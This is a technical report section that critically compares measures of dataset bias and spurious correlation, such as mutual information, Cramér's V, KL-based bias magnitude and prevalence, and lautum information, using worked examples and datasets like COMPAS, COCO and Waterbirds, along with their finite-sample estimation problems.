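Scoring each value separately is only as good as the list of values. The photos have two backgrounds because somebody decided to label them "water" and "land". Suppose that somebody else divides land into beach and everything else:

| | Boat | No boat | P(boat given value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Beach | 30 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Other land | 30 | 870 | 0.03 |
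| All land, merged | 60 | 890 | 0.06 |

Land was a weak clue that a photo had no boat under the original labels, but under the new ones a beach is a fairly strong clue that it has one, since boats appear in beach photos at six times the base rate. The photos are the same, and a model trained on them could have learned to recognise beaches under either set of labels. A value-level audit that used the original labels would have missed the link between beaches and boats, as would an attribute-level audit.

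The scores for the whole attribute rise as well. Mutual information goes from 0.110 to 0.195 bits, U(Y|S) from 0.235 to 0.415, and V from 0.535 to 0.675.

Splitting a value can never lower mutual information. A photo that shows a beach also shows land, so the finer value gives at least as much information about the class. Merging two values mixes their class proportions, and the entropy of the mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts. The entropy of the class label is 0.971 bits for beaches and 0.211 bits for other land, which averages 0.251 bits over all the land photos. After merging, it is 0.340 bits. The difference is 0.089 bits, and 95% of photos show land, so merging loses 0.085 bits of mutual information. Merging loses nothing only if the values have the same class proportions.

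For the same reason, we can't use mutual information to decide when to stop splitting values. It is highest when each photo has its own value, as with the file names that Nam and colleagues had to exclude from their definition of bias.

V lacks this one-way property because m can change when values merge. *Biased Heritage* also counts the AffectNet faces by seven apparent racial groups, and V for race and emotion is 0.041. Only 35% of the faces classed as Middle Eastern are happy, against 47% of all faces, and this group contributes 45% of χ² with under 7% of the images. Merging the groups into white and non-white cuts χ² by more than half and puts the Middle Eastern faces in a category in which 44% are happy. But V rises to 0.066, because the formula divides by m, which falls from 6 to 1. Someone comparing the two values of V would conclude that the coarser labels had revealed more bias.

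Researchers often merge racial groups. In COMPAS, the race attribute has six values. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) moves Asian and Native American defendants into "Other" because there are too few of them for good estimates. *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (2023) divides everyone into African-American and not African-American. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) and *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) separate Caucasian defendants from the rest. Hispanic defendants therefore share a category with white defendants in the African-American split and with Black defendants in the Caucasian split.

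*Ethical Adversaries* (2020) keeps only the 5,278 African-American and Caucasian defendants in COMPAS, and points out that many studies leave out minorities in this way. Discarding people also changes the base rates, so mutual information can go up or down. A figure for the correlation between race and risk in COMPAS is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the racial categories included.

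### Combinations of attributes

So far each photo has had one attribute, but a model can use several at once. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023) show in *Men Also Do Laundry* that combinations of attributes can be skewed even when the single attributes look balanced. They assigned half of the ten digits in MNIST to one group and half to the other, and turned three corner pixels of each image white or black. Each of these pixels was white equally often in both groups. But 80% of the images with white top-left and bottom-left pixels belonged to one group, as did 94% of the images with all three pixels white.

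This is possible because the opposite pattern holds in other images. The top-left pixel is balanced overall, so if the group makes up 80% of the images in which both pixels are white, it must make up less than half of those in which only the top-left pixel is white. The same kind of balancing occurs with the words "not" and "bad" in Schwartz and Stanovsky's film-review example.

One can treat two pixels as a single attribute with four values. Ignoring one pixel merges the four values into two, which here removes all of the mutual information. If the four values were equally common and each favoured one group by 80% to 20%, the pair would carry 0.278 bits and each pixel alone would carry none.

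The trained network learned the combinations. In its predictions, the group's share for the top-left and bottom-left pair rose from 80% to 92%, and its share for all three pixels rose from 94% to 100%. Existing measures of bias amplification, which treat each attribute separately, gave zero.

A natural example comes from imSitu. Men are the majority in photos of people unloading things and in photos taken indoors, but women are the majority in photos of people unloading things indoors. The men tend to be unloading packages outdoors, while the women tend to be unloading laundry or dishes. Part of the contrast may come from the score, which uses 50% as the neutral point even though only 41% of the people in these images are labelled female. As with the ovens in COCO, a setting in which 45% of the people were women would count as skewed towards men, despite being above the 41% base rate. Unloading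 indoors would count as skewed towards women with either neutral point, because the share of women is above both.

Zhao, Andrews and Xiang then copied images in COCO and imSitu until women and men appeared about equally often with each single object, verb or location. They trained models on the balanced data and measured how much each gender's share changed between the training labels and the predictions. In COCO, the average change was 5.5 percentage points for single objects and 21.9 points when they included combinations. In imSitu, the figures were 1.3 and 9.4. In CelebA, where they used hair colour in place of gender, the change was larger for single attributes, at 27.4 points, than with combinations included, at 23.1.

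The figures for combinations are probably too high. The measure includes any combination that occurs at least once with a given gender in both the training and test data. If a combination appears in only two or three images, its share of women can change a lot by chance. The measure also averages absolute changes, so chance changes in opposite directions don't cancel out.

There was a good reason for using absolute values, though. Signed scores can hide real effects when one averages them. In imSitu, the effect of single attributes on the gender prediction averaged 0.7 with signs and 11.9 without. (Mutual information avoids this problem, because it is an average of KL divergences and none of them is negative.)

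Listing every combination isn't practical. The 52 objects used from COCO form 1,326 pairs and more than four quadrillion possible sets. 79% of COCO images contain more than one labelled object. Yenamandra and colleagues assume that each sample has at most one spurious attribute, which keeps the search manageable but excludes cases like the laundry example.

### The case for one number per attribute

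Local scores quickly become too numerous to read. A facial-expression dataset with nine age groups, seven racial groups, two genders and seven emotions has 126 local scores but only three global ones. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found it impractical to print the local results for all 20 of their datasets, so they showed one as an example.

*AgentHabit* (2026) has the same problem on a larger scale. It describes 3,612 runs by AI agents along 23 axes of behaviour and examines which axes are associated. The axes form 253 pairs, and even one value of V per pair gives about as many numbers as anyone could compare.

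A common scale also helps in comparing kinds of bias. *DSAP* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) argues that because each kind of demographic bias has its own measure and range, nobody can tell which kind is worse in a given dataset. It proposes one similarity index for all of them. To measure stereotypical bias, the index compares the mix of groups in each class with the mix in the rest of the dataset and averages over the classes. For the photos this gives 0.389, the share of boat photos that show water (40%) minus the share of other photos that do (1.1%). Each class counts equally in the average, however rare it is, but common values can still outweigh rare ones.

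A single number also gives an auditor less freedom to choose which result to report. Someone with 126 scores can emphasize the most alarming or the most reassuring one. The most extreme scores also tend to belong to rare values, where a few samples can change the score substantially, while an average over the attribute gives those values little weight.

These advantages are real but smaller than they look. The choice of categories can change a global score as much as the choice of a headline can, and it is harder for a reader to notice. Giving rare values little weight protects against noise only by ignoring rare clues in general, including the strong ones.

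For finding shortcuts, Kuang and colleagues are right that the value is the better unit, because a model responds to the water in a photo, not to the average background. They later return to a single number by adding up how common the strongly biased values are. A global score is still useful for deciding which of 253 tables to inspect first. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, recommends reading V together with the table it came from. An auditor who does so can see the 40 boats on water and ask whether anyone has checked the beach backgrounds.

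## Does measuring divergence and prevalence repair the flaws?

Kuang and colleagues want a measure that conditions on the spurious attribute, allows for base rates, scores each value separately, and compares the class distributions themselves instead of their entropies. They propose a pair of numbers. The first is the bias magnitude of a value s, the KL divergence between the base rates of the classes and the class proportions among samples with that value:

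magnitude(s) = KL(P(Y), P(Y|S=s)) = Σ P(y) ln (P(y) / P(y|s)).

The second is the bias prevalence of the whole attribute. It is the share of the dataset whose value has a magnitude above a chosen threshold θ:

prevalence = Σ P(s), summed over the values with magnitude(s) > θ.

The logarithms are natural, so magnitudes and θ are in nats. For the 1,000 photos,

magnitude(water) = 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.80) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.20) = 1.15 nats, and

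magnitude(land) = 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.063) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.937) = 0.01 nats.

With θ at 0.1, only water counts as biased, and the prevalence is 0.05. This ranking makes more sense than the one from P(y|s), where land was the better clue. An attribute independent of the target now scores zero however common the classes are, and a value that swaps the proportions of two classes scores high.

The threshold also changes how the samples are sorted. Nam and colleagues' rule labels 930 of the photos bias-aligned and 70 bias-conflicting. Kuang and colleagues apply those labels only to samples with a biased value and call the rest bias-neutral, which leaves 40 aligned photos (boats on water), 10 conflicting ones (empty water) and 950 neutral ones. The 890 photos of land without a boat no longer make the dataset look 93% aligned. However, the 60 photos of boats on land no longer count as bias-conflicting,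 even though a model that relied on water would miss those boats.

### How high a bar is 0.1?

At θ = 0.1, Kuang and colleagues report a prevalence of 0.08 for COCO, 0.15 for COMPAS and 1 for the existing benchmarks. They conclude that the benchmarks represent real bias poorly, because nearly every benchmark sample contains a strong clue to its label, while most samples in real-world datasets do not.

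With two equally common classes, a value reaches the threshold of 0.1 nats only if it makes one of them about 71% likely. If a class has a base rate of 10%, the value has to raise its probability to about 28%, and if the base rate is 1%, to about 13%. Many associations that people worry about fall below the threshold. For example, the 59% that ProPublica reported for Black defendants in COMPAS would give a divergence of less than 0.02 nats against a base rate of one half.

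The COMPAS prevalence of 0.15 fits this arithmetic. Roughly half of the defendants in the dataset are Black, so "Black" can't be one of the biased values, which must be smaller racial groups. By this measure, the Black defendants at the centre of ProPublica's investigation are bias-neutral samples. That may fairly reflect how little race alone helps a model predict the risk level, but it would be a poor reason to stop an audit.

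The COCO figure of 0.08 is harder to explain. Prevalence is always the sum of the base rates of some of the attribute's values. In the counts from *Balancing the Picture*, 72% of the people with an identified gender are men and 28% are women, so with gender as the attribute the prevalence could only be 0, 0.28, 0.72 or 1. Counting images without an identified gender as a third value still rules out 0.08, because the smallest group, women, is then 10% of the images. A table with objects as the attribute's values and gender as the target could produce 0.08, with skateboards used to predict that a person is a man. If the figure comes from such a table, it describes a different correlation from the one with gender as the attribute and skateboards as the target.

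### Which distribution comes first?

Kuang and colleagues put the base rates first in the KL divergence, but the reverse order, KL(P(Y|S=s), P(Y)), is the one that averages to mutual information over the values of S. It is also an established measure. *Novel Brain Complexity Measures Based on Information Theory* calls it "mutual surprise", and *Information Guided Exploration of Scalar Values and Isocontours in Ensemble Datasets* uses it to find informative values in scientific data.

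For the photos, the order makes little difference: water gets 1.15 nats with the base rates first and 1.36 in reverse, and land gets 0.01 either way. On a benchmark with a strong correlation, the two diverge. The next table gives the magnitude of each value for ten equally common classes, with the conflicting samples spread evenly over the other nine:

| Samples aligned | Base rates first (nats) | Reverse order (nats) |
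|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 2.38 | 1.99 |
| 98% | 3.20 | 2.16 |
| 99.5% | 4.44 | 2.26 |
| 100% | infinite | 2.30 |

The reverse order can't exceed −ln P(y) for the favoured class, or 2.30 nats here, and it is already close to that limit at 98%. The divergence has no limit when the base rates come first. Going from 98% to 99.5% removes three quarters of the counterexamples, which adds 1.25 nats in the first column (base rates first) and only 0.10 in the second (the reverse). This is a reason to prefer the order that Kuang and colleagues chose, if a shortage of counterexamples is what causes models to learn spurious correlations.

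However, a single empty cell makes the magnitude infinite. In the earlier seasons example, winter raises the probability of "no boat" only from 0.90 to 1, but its magnitude is infinite because no winter photo has a boat. Taking the divergence in the reverse order gives 0.105 nats. An auditor who ranked values by magnitude would put winter far above water.

In the artificial facial-expression dataset from *Biased Heritage*, where all the angry faces are white and none of the sad ones are, every racial group has an empty cell and therefore an infinite magnitude. So does each background in the 100% version of Waterbirds. When every magnitude is infinite, the values cannot be ranked, but the prevalence can still be calculated because infinity is above any threshold.

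### What the average means

The average of the magnitudes, weighted by how common each value is, also has a name. Palomar and Verdú (2008), in *Lautum Information*, studied what happens to mutual information when its two distributions swap places. ("Lautum" is "mutual" spelled backwards, and also Latin for "elegant".) The result is

L(S;Y) = Σ P(s) P(y) ln (P(s) P(y) / P(s, y)),

where the sum runs over all the cells of the joint table. Dividing P(s) out of the fraction turns this into Σ P(s) × magnitude(s). *Lautum Regularization for Semi-supervised Transfer Learning* (2019) writes it in the same way, as an average of divergences with the unconditional distribution first.

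Like mutual information, lautum information is zero only under independence, and it is symmetric. Conditioning on the label instead of the background would therefore give the same average, though the individual scores would differ. But *Umlaut information* (2025) notes that lautum information, unlike mutual information, is not a combination of entropies. The entropy of the target therefore sets no upper limit on it. At 99.5% alignment, lautum information is 4.44 nats, almost twice the entropy of the ten classes.

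Palomar and Verdú also explain the two orders using a gambler who bets on a roulette wheel with side information, such as tips. If the tips are informative, mutual information is how much they can increase the growth rate of the gambler's wealth. If the gambler bets the same way at a wheel unrelated to the tips, lautum information is how much lower the growth rate is than if the gambler had ignored them.

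The same reasoning applies to a classifier that uses only the background. In the training photos, 80% of the water pictures have a boat, so the classifier gives boats a probability of 0.80 whenever it detects water. On those pictures, this lowers its average loss by 1.36 nats compared with a model that uses only the base rates. If the classifier is then used on new photos where 10% still have a boat but the background is independent of the boats, its average loss on the water pictures is 1.15 nats higher than the base-rate model's.

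The reverse order therefore measures how much the shortcut lowers a model's loss in training, while the order used by Kuang and colleagues measures how much the same shortcut raises the loss once the correlation is gone. Their order fits the definition in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, by which a spurious correlation is present in the training data and absent from the test data. It also makes the infinite scores less absurd. A model that has learned with complete certainty that winter photos never have a boat will have an infinite loss on the first one that does. Real models are rarely that certain, and they receive more information than the season, so the score describes the shortcut and not the trained model.

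Averaged over all the photos, the gain is 0.076 nats and the loss is 0.067. Palomar and Verdú found that the loss is at least as large as the gain in many cases of interest. One is a channel that flips each bit with a fixed probability, which is comparable to a balanced benchmark with two classes. They also found cases where the loss is smaller than the gain, as it is for the photos.

A prevalence is hard to interpret without knowing the order of the distributions in the divergence and the unit, because either can decide whether a value counts as biased. In the CelebA hair-colour task, the value "man" has a magnitude of 0.18 nats with the base rates first and 0.098 in reverse, while "woman" has about 0.03 either way. At θ = 0.1, the prevalence is 0.42 with the base rates first, since 42% of the people are men, and zero in reverse. Calculating the reverse-order divergence in bits, with the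 threshold still at 0.1, would raise the magnitude for "man" to 0.14 and the prevalence to 0.42.

### Which class does the value favour?

To call a sample aligned or conflicting, one has to know which class its attribute value is paired with. KL divergence doesn't identify that class, whichever order its arguments are in. Kuang and colleagues take the pairing from a function g, as in Nam and colleagues' benchmark recipe. The designer of a benchmark chooses the pairs, but in data that wasn't built as a benchmark, someone has to work them out.

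With two classes, one can match a value with the class whose probability it raises, but with three the choice is less clear. Suppose that the base rates are 60%, 30% and 10%, and that among samples with a certain value they are 40%, 25% and 35%. The magnitude is 0.17 nats, enough to count as biased at θ = 0.1. The first class is still the most common, so a model that saw only this value would choose it, but the value has made that class less likely and has raised the probability of only the third. Choosing g by P(y|s) would match the value with the first class, while choosing it by excess or lift would match it with the third, so different samples would count as "aligned". After the divergence has found a value, the old single-cell measures are therefore still needed to match it with a class.

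### Does high prevalence force the base rates to match?

Kuang and colleagues prove two propositions, both for two classes and two values, about what a benchmark designer assumes by making every value biased. Under the first, the base rate of each value must be close to that of its class.

The proof uses the excess, P(y|s) − P(y), and counts a value as biased if its excess is more than a fraction θ of the largest possible one. Call the base rate of boats p and that of water q. The excess of water can be at most 1 − p and the excess of land at most p, so both values are biased if

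excess of water > θ(1 − p), and excess of land > θp.

The excess of land equals q/(1 − q) times the excess of water. Even if water settled the matter completely, the excess of land would be only q(1 − p)/(1 − q). For this to reach θp, water must be common enough:

q ≥ θp / (1 − p + θp).

Water can't be too common either. There are no more boats on water than there are boats, so P(boat|water) is at most p/q. But water counts as biased only if P(boat|water) is at least p + θ(1 − p), which gives

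q ≤ p / (p + θ(1 − p)).

As θ approaches 1, both limits approach p, and q is squeezed between them.

For lower thresholds, the limits leave a lot of room. If 10% of the photos have a boat, the possible range for water is as follows:

| θ, as a share of the maximum | Lowest base rate of water | Highest base rate of water |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.526 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.182 |
| 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.110 |

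At θ = 0.9, the base rates must match closely. At θ = 0.1, water could be nine times rarer than boats or five times more common, and both values could still be biased. The proposition is correct in the limit and describes benchmarks with 95% or 98% alignment well, but it doesn't support the general claim that high prevalence implies matched base rates.

The letter θ also has two meanings. It is a share of the maximum excess in the proof and a number of nats for COCO and COMPAS. The KL magnitude has no finite maximum, so one can't convert between the two without knowing the base rates. In the photos, water reaches 78% of its maximum excess and land 37%, so both are biased at θ = 0.1 under the proof's definition, and the prevalence is 1. With θ = 0.1 nats, the prevalence is only 0.05.

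### Does it force the classes to be equally common?

The second proposition assumes matched base rates, the condition the first one ends with. One class and its paired value both have a base rate p below one half, and the other class and value both have 1 − p. Let φ be the share of the maximum excess that the rare value reaches. The common value reaches the same share because the base rates match.

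For the rare value, the probability of its own class is p + φ(1 − p) and that of the other class is (1 − φ)(1 − p). Putting these into the KL magnitude gives

t(p) = p × ln x + ln(1/(1 − φ)), where x = p(1 − φ) / (p + φ(1 − p)).

For the common value, the same steps give t(1 − p). The question is then how t changes with p. Its derivative is

ln x − x + 1,

which is zero at x = 1 and negative for any x between 0 and 1. Since x is below 1 whenever there is a correlation, t falls as p rises. (One line of the printed derivation has a stray factor of p in front of the logarithm, but the next line is correct.) So as a class gets rarer, the magnitude of the rare value goes up, towards ln(1/(1 − φ)). The magnitude of the common value goes down, towards zero.

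This is the general form of the difference between water and land. Kuang and colleagues conclude that high prevalence implies uniform base rates, because otherwise the common value would drop below the threshold.

Whether it does depends on the strength of the correlation as well as on θ:

| Rare class | Rare value, φ = 0.5 | Common value, φ = 0.5 | Rare value, φ = 0.95 | Common value, φ = 0.95 |
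|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.02 | 2.47 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.54 | 0.01 | 2.70 | 0.10 |

With φ at 0.5, the classes do need to be fairly even, because the common value reaches 0.1 nats only if the rare class makes up at least about 39% of the data. But with φ at 0.95, the common value is still just above 0.1 nats when the rare class is 5% of the data. The prevalence is then 1 even though one class is 19 times as common as the other, so "uniform" is too strong a word. The proposition does establish that, in an unbalanced dataset, the common value always has the lower magnitude and is the first to drop out as θ rises.

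### Low and high

Kuang and colleagues use the pair of numbers to design new test datasets with ten classes and ten values. They name three settings by whether magnitude and prevalence are low or high:

| Setting | Biased values | P(y given s) for a biased value |
|---|---|---|
| High magnitude, high prevalence | 10 | 0.98 |
| High magnitude, low prevalence | 1 | 0.98 |
| Low magnitude, low prevalence | 10 | 0.5 |

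The first is the traditional diagonal benchmark. The other two are meant to resemble found data. Kuang and colleagues leave out the combination of low magnitude and high prevalence because they hold that it can't exist. Prevalence counts only values above the threshold, so if every magnitude is low, there is nothing to count.

That is true by definition if "low" means "below θ". Otherwise, a weak correlation can affect every sample. In the "low magnitude, low prevalence" setting, each of the ten values raises the probability of a class from 0.10 to 0.50, a magnitude of 0.37 nats. The prevalence of this setting is therefore 1 for any θ below 0.37, including the 0.1 used for COCO and COMPAS.

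In their experiments, Kuang and colleagues use θ = 0 for this setting, so every sample is either aligned or conflicting. By their definition, the dataset therefore has high prevalence. They acknowledge that choosing a threshold is not intuitive when all the values have similar magnitudes, and they add a variant in which only five values are at 0.5 and the other five are supposed to be neutral.

A further difficulty is that keeping the classes equally common makes the supposedly neutral values biased too. In the setting with one biased value, suppose that 98% of the red images show a 6. Red and 6 each make up a tenth of the data, so 98% of the 6s are red. The other 2% of the 6s are spread over nine colours, so only 0.2% of the green images show a 6, instead of 10%. Green is thus a strong clue that the digit is not a 6. Each of the nine colours other than red has a magnitude of 0.29 nats, so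 all ten values count as biased at θ = 0.1.

(In the reverse order, green would score 0.094 nats and stay just below the threshold, because that order gives little weight to a class that has nearly vanished.) Green also isn't correlated with any one class. Each of the other nine digits makes up 11% of the green images, so no sample can sensibly be called aligned.

In the variant with five biased values, the same effect gives the other five a magnitude of 0.11 nats. So at the threshold that Kuang and colleagues apply to real datasets, every one of these settings has a prevalence of 1. The table shows how the picture changes with θ. It also includes the photos, Waterbirds and the CelebA hair-colour task, worked out from the published counts:

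| Prevalence at | θ = 0.02 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.4 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten values at 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One value at 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ten values at 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Five values at 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Photos | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Waterbirds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| CelebA, hair colour and gender | 1 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

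With a threshold of 0.4 nats, the settings would match their names. The diagonal benchmark and Waterbirds would keep a prevalence of 1, the setting with one biased value would have 0.10, and the weak setting would have zero. COCO and COMPAS would have at most the 0.08 and 0.15 already reported, since raising θ cannot raise the prevalence. The contrast between benchmarks and found data would therefore remain. But small changes to the threshold would change these results. Below 0.37 nats, the weak setting's prevalence jumps to 1, and above 0.43, the prevalence for Waterbirds drops to 0.26 because land no longer counts as biased.

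The experiments don't depend much on the definitions. Kuang and colleagues vary the magnitude by changing P(y|s), which they describe as a proxy, and the prevalence by changing how many values they pair with a class. A designer controls both directly, but someone auditing an existing dataset has no such list of paired values and has to rely on θ.

### Two numbers or one?

The pair does reveal a strong but rare correlation that an average hides. In the earlier dataset with only 5 water photos, mutual information made the background look harmless. The magnitude of water is still 1.15 nats, and the average is low because the prevalence is only 0.005. An auditor who expects the model to be used at a harbour can act on the magnitude and disregard the prevalence.

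Prevalence alone is less informative than an average because it discards how far each value is from the threshold. With two equally common classes and two equally common values, 70% alignment gives a magnitude of 0.09 nats and 72% gives 0.11. At θ = 0.1, this change moves the prevalence from 0 to 1. Prevalence also ranks the season, at 0.50, well above the background, at 0.05, although the season never justifies answering "boat".

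Prevalence also depends on how people collect and label the data. Including each boat photo nine times to balance the classes hardly changes the magnitude of water (1.13 nats instead of 1.15), but it raises the prevalence from 0.05 to 0.21 because many of the copies show water. Adding 9,000 photos of empty fields cuts the prevalence to 0.005.

Splitting land into beach and other land raises the prevalence from 0.05 to 0.10 at θ = 0.1, since beaches have a magnitude of 0.55 nats. At θ = 0.03, the same split raises it from 0.05 to 1, because the remaining land is a clearer sign that there is no boat. Splitting can also lower the prevalence. If 10 of the 50 water photos turned out to be puddles, with one boat among them, puddles would match the base rate and those photos would no longer count toward the prevalence. By contrast, Palomar and Verdú prove that processing one of the variables can't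 increase lautum information, so merging values never raises it and splitting them never lowers it.

An older measure combines strength and frequency without a threshold. Smyth and Goodman (1992), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Rule Induction from Databases*, were looking for a way to learn if-then rules automatically from examples. Their J-measure scores a rule such as "if water, then boat". Sautter, in *Class JMeasure*, a page of documentation for a data-mining library, gives the formula

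J = P(s, y) log (P(y|s) / P(y)) + P(s, not y) log (P(not y|s) / P(not y)).

For two classes, this is the base rate of the value times its reverse-order divergence. Water gets 0.05 × 1.36 = 0.068 nats and land gets 0.95 × 0.009 = 0.008, and the two add up to the mutual information. Winter gets 0.053 and summer 0.022, so water correctly ranks highest. The measure never becomes infinite, but it has the weakness that Kuang and colleagues wanted to avoid. With only five water photos, water's score falls to 0.007 nats, and we can't tell from that score whether a clue is rare and strong or common and weak.

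To keep strength and frequency separate, it seems better to report both for every value and omit the threshold. A graph of prevalence against θ shows both as a descending staircase. Each value adds a block whose height is its base rate and whose length is its magnitude, so the area under the staircase is the lautum information. For the photos, the curve starts at 1, drops to 0.05 at 0.01 nats, where land stops counting, and stays there until 1.15 nats. For CelebA, it drops from 1 to 0.42 at 0.03 nats and to zero at 0.18. Any threshold between 0.01 and 1.15 therefore gives the same answer for the photos, but CelebA has no such safe range.

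## How reliable are the estimates from a finite dataset?

The 1,000 photos are a sample, and another 1,000 from the same source would give a slightly different table. The rarer a value is, the more its scores would change. In the original table, 40 of the 50 water photos have a boat, so the estimate of P(boat|water) is 0.80. Wilson's method, a standard way to put a range around a proportion, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.89. With only 5 water photos, 4 of them with a boat, the estimate is still 0.80, but the interval is 0.38 to 0.96. Land appears in 950 photos, so the interval for P(no boat|land) is narrower, from 0.92 to 0.95.

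The uncertainty carries over to every measure that uses P(y|s). If the base rate of boats is exactly 0.10, the interval for 5 photos corresponds to a lift between 3.8 and 9.6 and a bias magnitude between 0.2 and 2.7 nats. An auditor with only these 5 photos could be fairly sure that water makes a boat more likely, but would know little about how much more likely.

### Empty cells and smoothing

Kuang and colleagues' magnitude is infinite if a class never occurs with a value, and a small sample can easily miss a class. For example, if P(boat|water) is really 0.80, there is a 33% chance (0.80⁵) that 5 water photos all have a boat.

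Large datasets have the same problem if they have many cells. In Colored MNIST with 99.5% alignment, about 300 images fall in the 90 off-diagonal cells, an average of 3.3 per cell. If each of those images takes one of the nine wrong colours at random, about three cells will be empty. The chance that every colour has a finite magnitude is about 4%.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which means adding a small constant to every count. Suppose that all 5 water photos have a boat, and keep the base rate at 0.10:

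| Added to each count | P(boat given water) | Magnitude of water (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 5.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.44 |

The magnitude is now finite, but it depends mostly on the constant. Adding the same constant to every count also pulls the estimate for each value towards an even split between the classes. For example, if a value appears in only one photo, and that photo has no boat, adding 1 to each count gives a P(boat|s) of 1/3. That is more than three times the base rate, even though the photo is evidence for a probability below the base rate.

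Adding imaginary photos in the same proportions as the base rates is safer. With five of them, containing half a boat in total, the single photo without a boat gives an estimate of 0.08. Four boats in 5 water photos give 0.45 and 40 in 50 give 0.74, so the estimate moves away from the base rate only as evidence accumulates. However, this method makes a rare clue look weak even when it is strong.

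### Why mutual information comes out too high

Mutual information has a different problem, because chance biases its estimates in one direction. A fair coin, for example, has an entropy of 1 bit. If we estimate that entropy from two flips, half the time the flips match and the observed frequencies give an entropy of zero. Otherwise they give 1 bit, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) notes that, in general, observed frequencies are unbiased estimates of probabilities, but the entropy calculated from them is too low on average.

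For k possible outcomes and N samples, the shortfall is about (k − 1)/2N nats, a result known as the Miller–Madow correction. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, uses it to work out the error for pairs of variables. Mutual information equals H(S) + H(Y) − H(S,Y), and the joint entropy has the largest shortfall because it has the most possible outcomes. With |S| values and |Y| classes, the error is

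−(|S| − 1)/2N − (|Y| − 1)/2N + (|S||Y| − 1)/2N = (|S| − 1)(|Y| − 1)/2N nats.

The photos have two background values and two classes, so the error is 0.0005 nats, which is negligible next to their mutual information of 0.076 nats. With ten values, ten classes and the same 1,000 samples, the error is 81/2,000, or about 0.04 nats. An attribute unrelated to the label would then score more than half as high as the background does in the photos.

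The estimate of conditional entropy is too low by |S|(|Y| − 1)/2N, which is 0.045 nats for the ten-by-ten table. Since a low conditional entropy counts as a strong correlation, this error also exaggerates the correlation.

The correction matters most when comparing attributes with different numbers of values. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) subtracts a term of the same form before comparing pairs of variables. Splitting a value in two always adds to the expected error, so some of the gain in mutual information from finer labels is noise. In the beach example, the extra value adds only about 0.0007 bits of expected error, which explains very little of the 0.085-bit gain.

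Subtracting the error brings the estimate closer to the true value on average, but Bâ proves that it leaves the spread unchanged in large samples. The formula also fails when the table has too many cells for the data. For the two lists of ten random digits in the TorchMetrics example, it would subtract 4.05 nats, although the mutual information between two digits can't exceed 2.30 nats.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports the same failure in practice. In well-filled tables, the correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between repeated runs. In sparse tables, it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.2 bits. Mutual information cannot be negative, so a reader can at least tell that those estimates are wrong. Three more elaborate corrections also failed in sparse tables, but none produced an obviously impossible value.

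*Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003), the standard reference on the subject, shows that even bias-corrected estimates can be badly biased when data are scarce, and that the usual confidence intervals greatly understate the error. A simple check, which works for any measure in this report, is to shuffle the labels many times and recalculate the measure each time. Shuffling destroys any real association, so the average score shows how much chance alone produces.

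### The z-statistic

The significance test that Gardner and colleagues use instead of cut-offs for rare words is a z-statistic for each pairing of a word with a label:

z = (P(y|s) − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

n is the number of samples with the value, and p₀ is the probability expected without bias. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. The SNLI analysis sets p₀ to the uniform rate of one third. It divides the 1% significance level by the 28,000 words tested, so a word needs a z of about 5 to count as significant.

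For the photos, p₀ is better set to the base rate of 0.10. Water then gets

z = 0.70 / √(0.09/50) = 16.5,

but with 5 photos and the same P(boat|water) of 0.80, it gets only 5.2. The z-statistic grows with the square root of n, so it mixes the strength of a correlation with the number of samples. A value that raised the probability of a boat from 0.10 to just 0.12 would also reach 16.5 if it appeared in about 61,000 photos. In SNLI, the two words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to". Gardner and colleagues explain that high scores often belong to very common words with slight deviations.

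They also show that, under their model of biased data collection, the test becomes more likely to flag any bias as the dataset grows. When they repeated the test on about a quarter of SNLI, it flagged far fewer words. Counting flagged words is therefore a valid way to compare the bias of two datasets only if they are the same size.

With very few samples, the z-statistic is unreliable even as a test, because it relies on a normal approximation that, as Gardner and colleagues note, holds only for large n. Finding 4 boats in 5 photos gives a z of 5.2, which implies that chance would produce such a result about once in 11 million tries. The exact probability of at least 4 boats is 0.00046, or about once in 2,200 tries. The 5 photos would therefore pass the threshold used for SNLI only under the approximation.

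Wu and colleagues base their filter on the z-statistic, which they compute for words, word pairs, length, the overlap between the two sentences, and the predictions of a model given only the second sentence. The filter builds a new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it finds the features with the highest z for each label in the data accepted so far, then rejects new examples that pair one of those features with that label.

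It makes sense for a filter to favour common features, because they affect the most examples. But this filter always selects a fixed number of top-ranked features, even if none passes a significance test, so it can keep discarding data after the real biases are gone.

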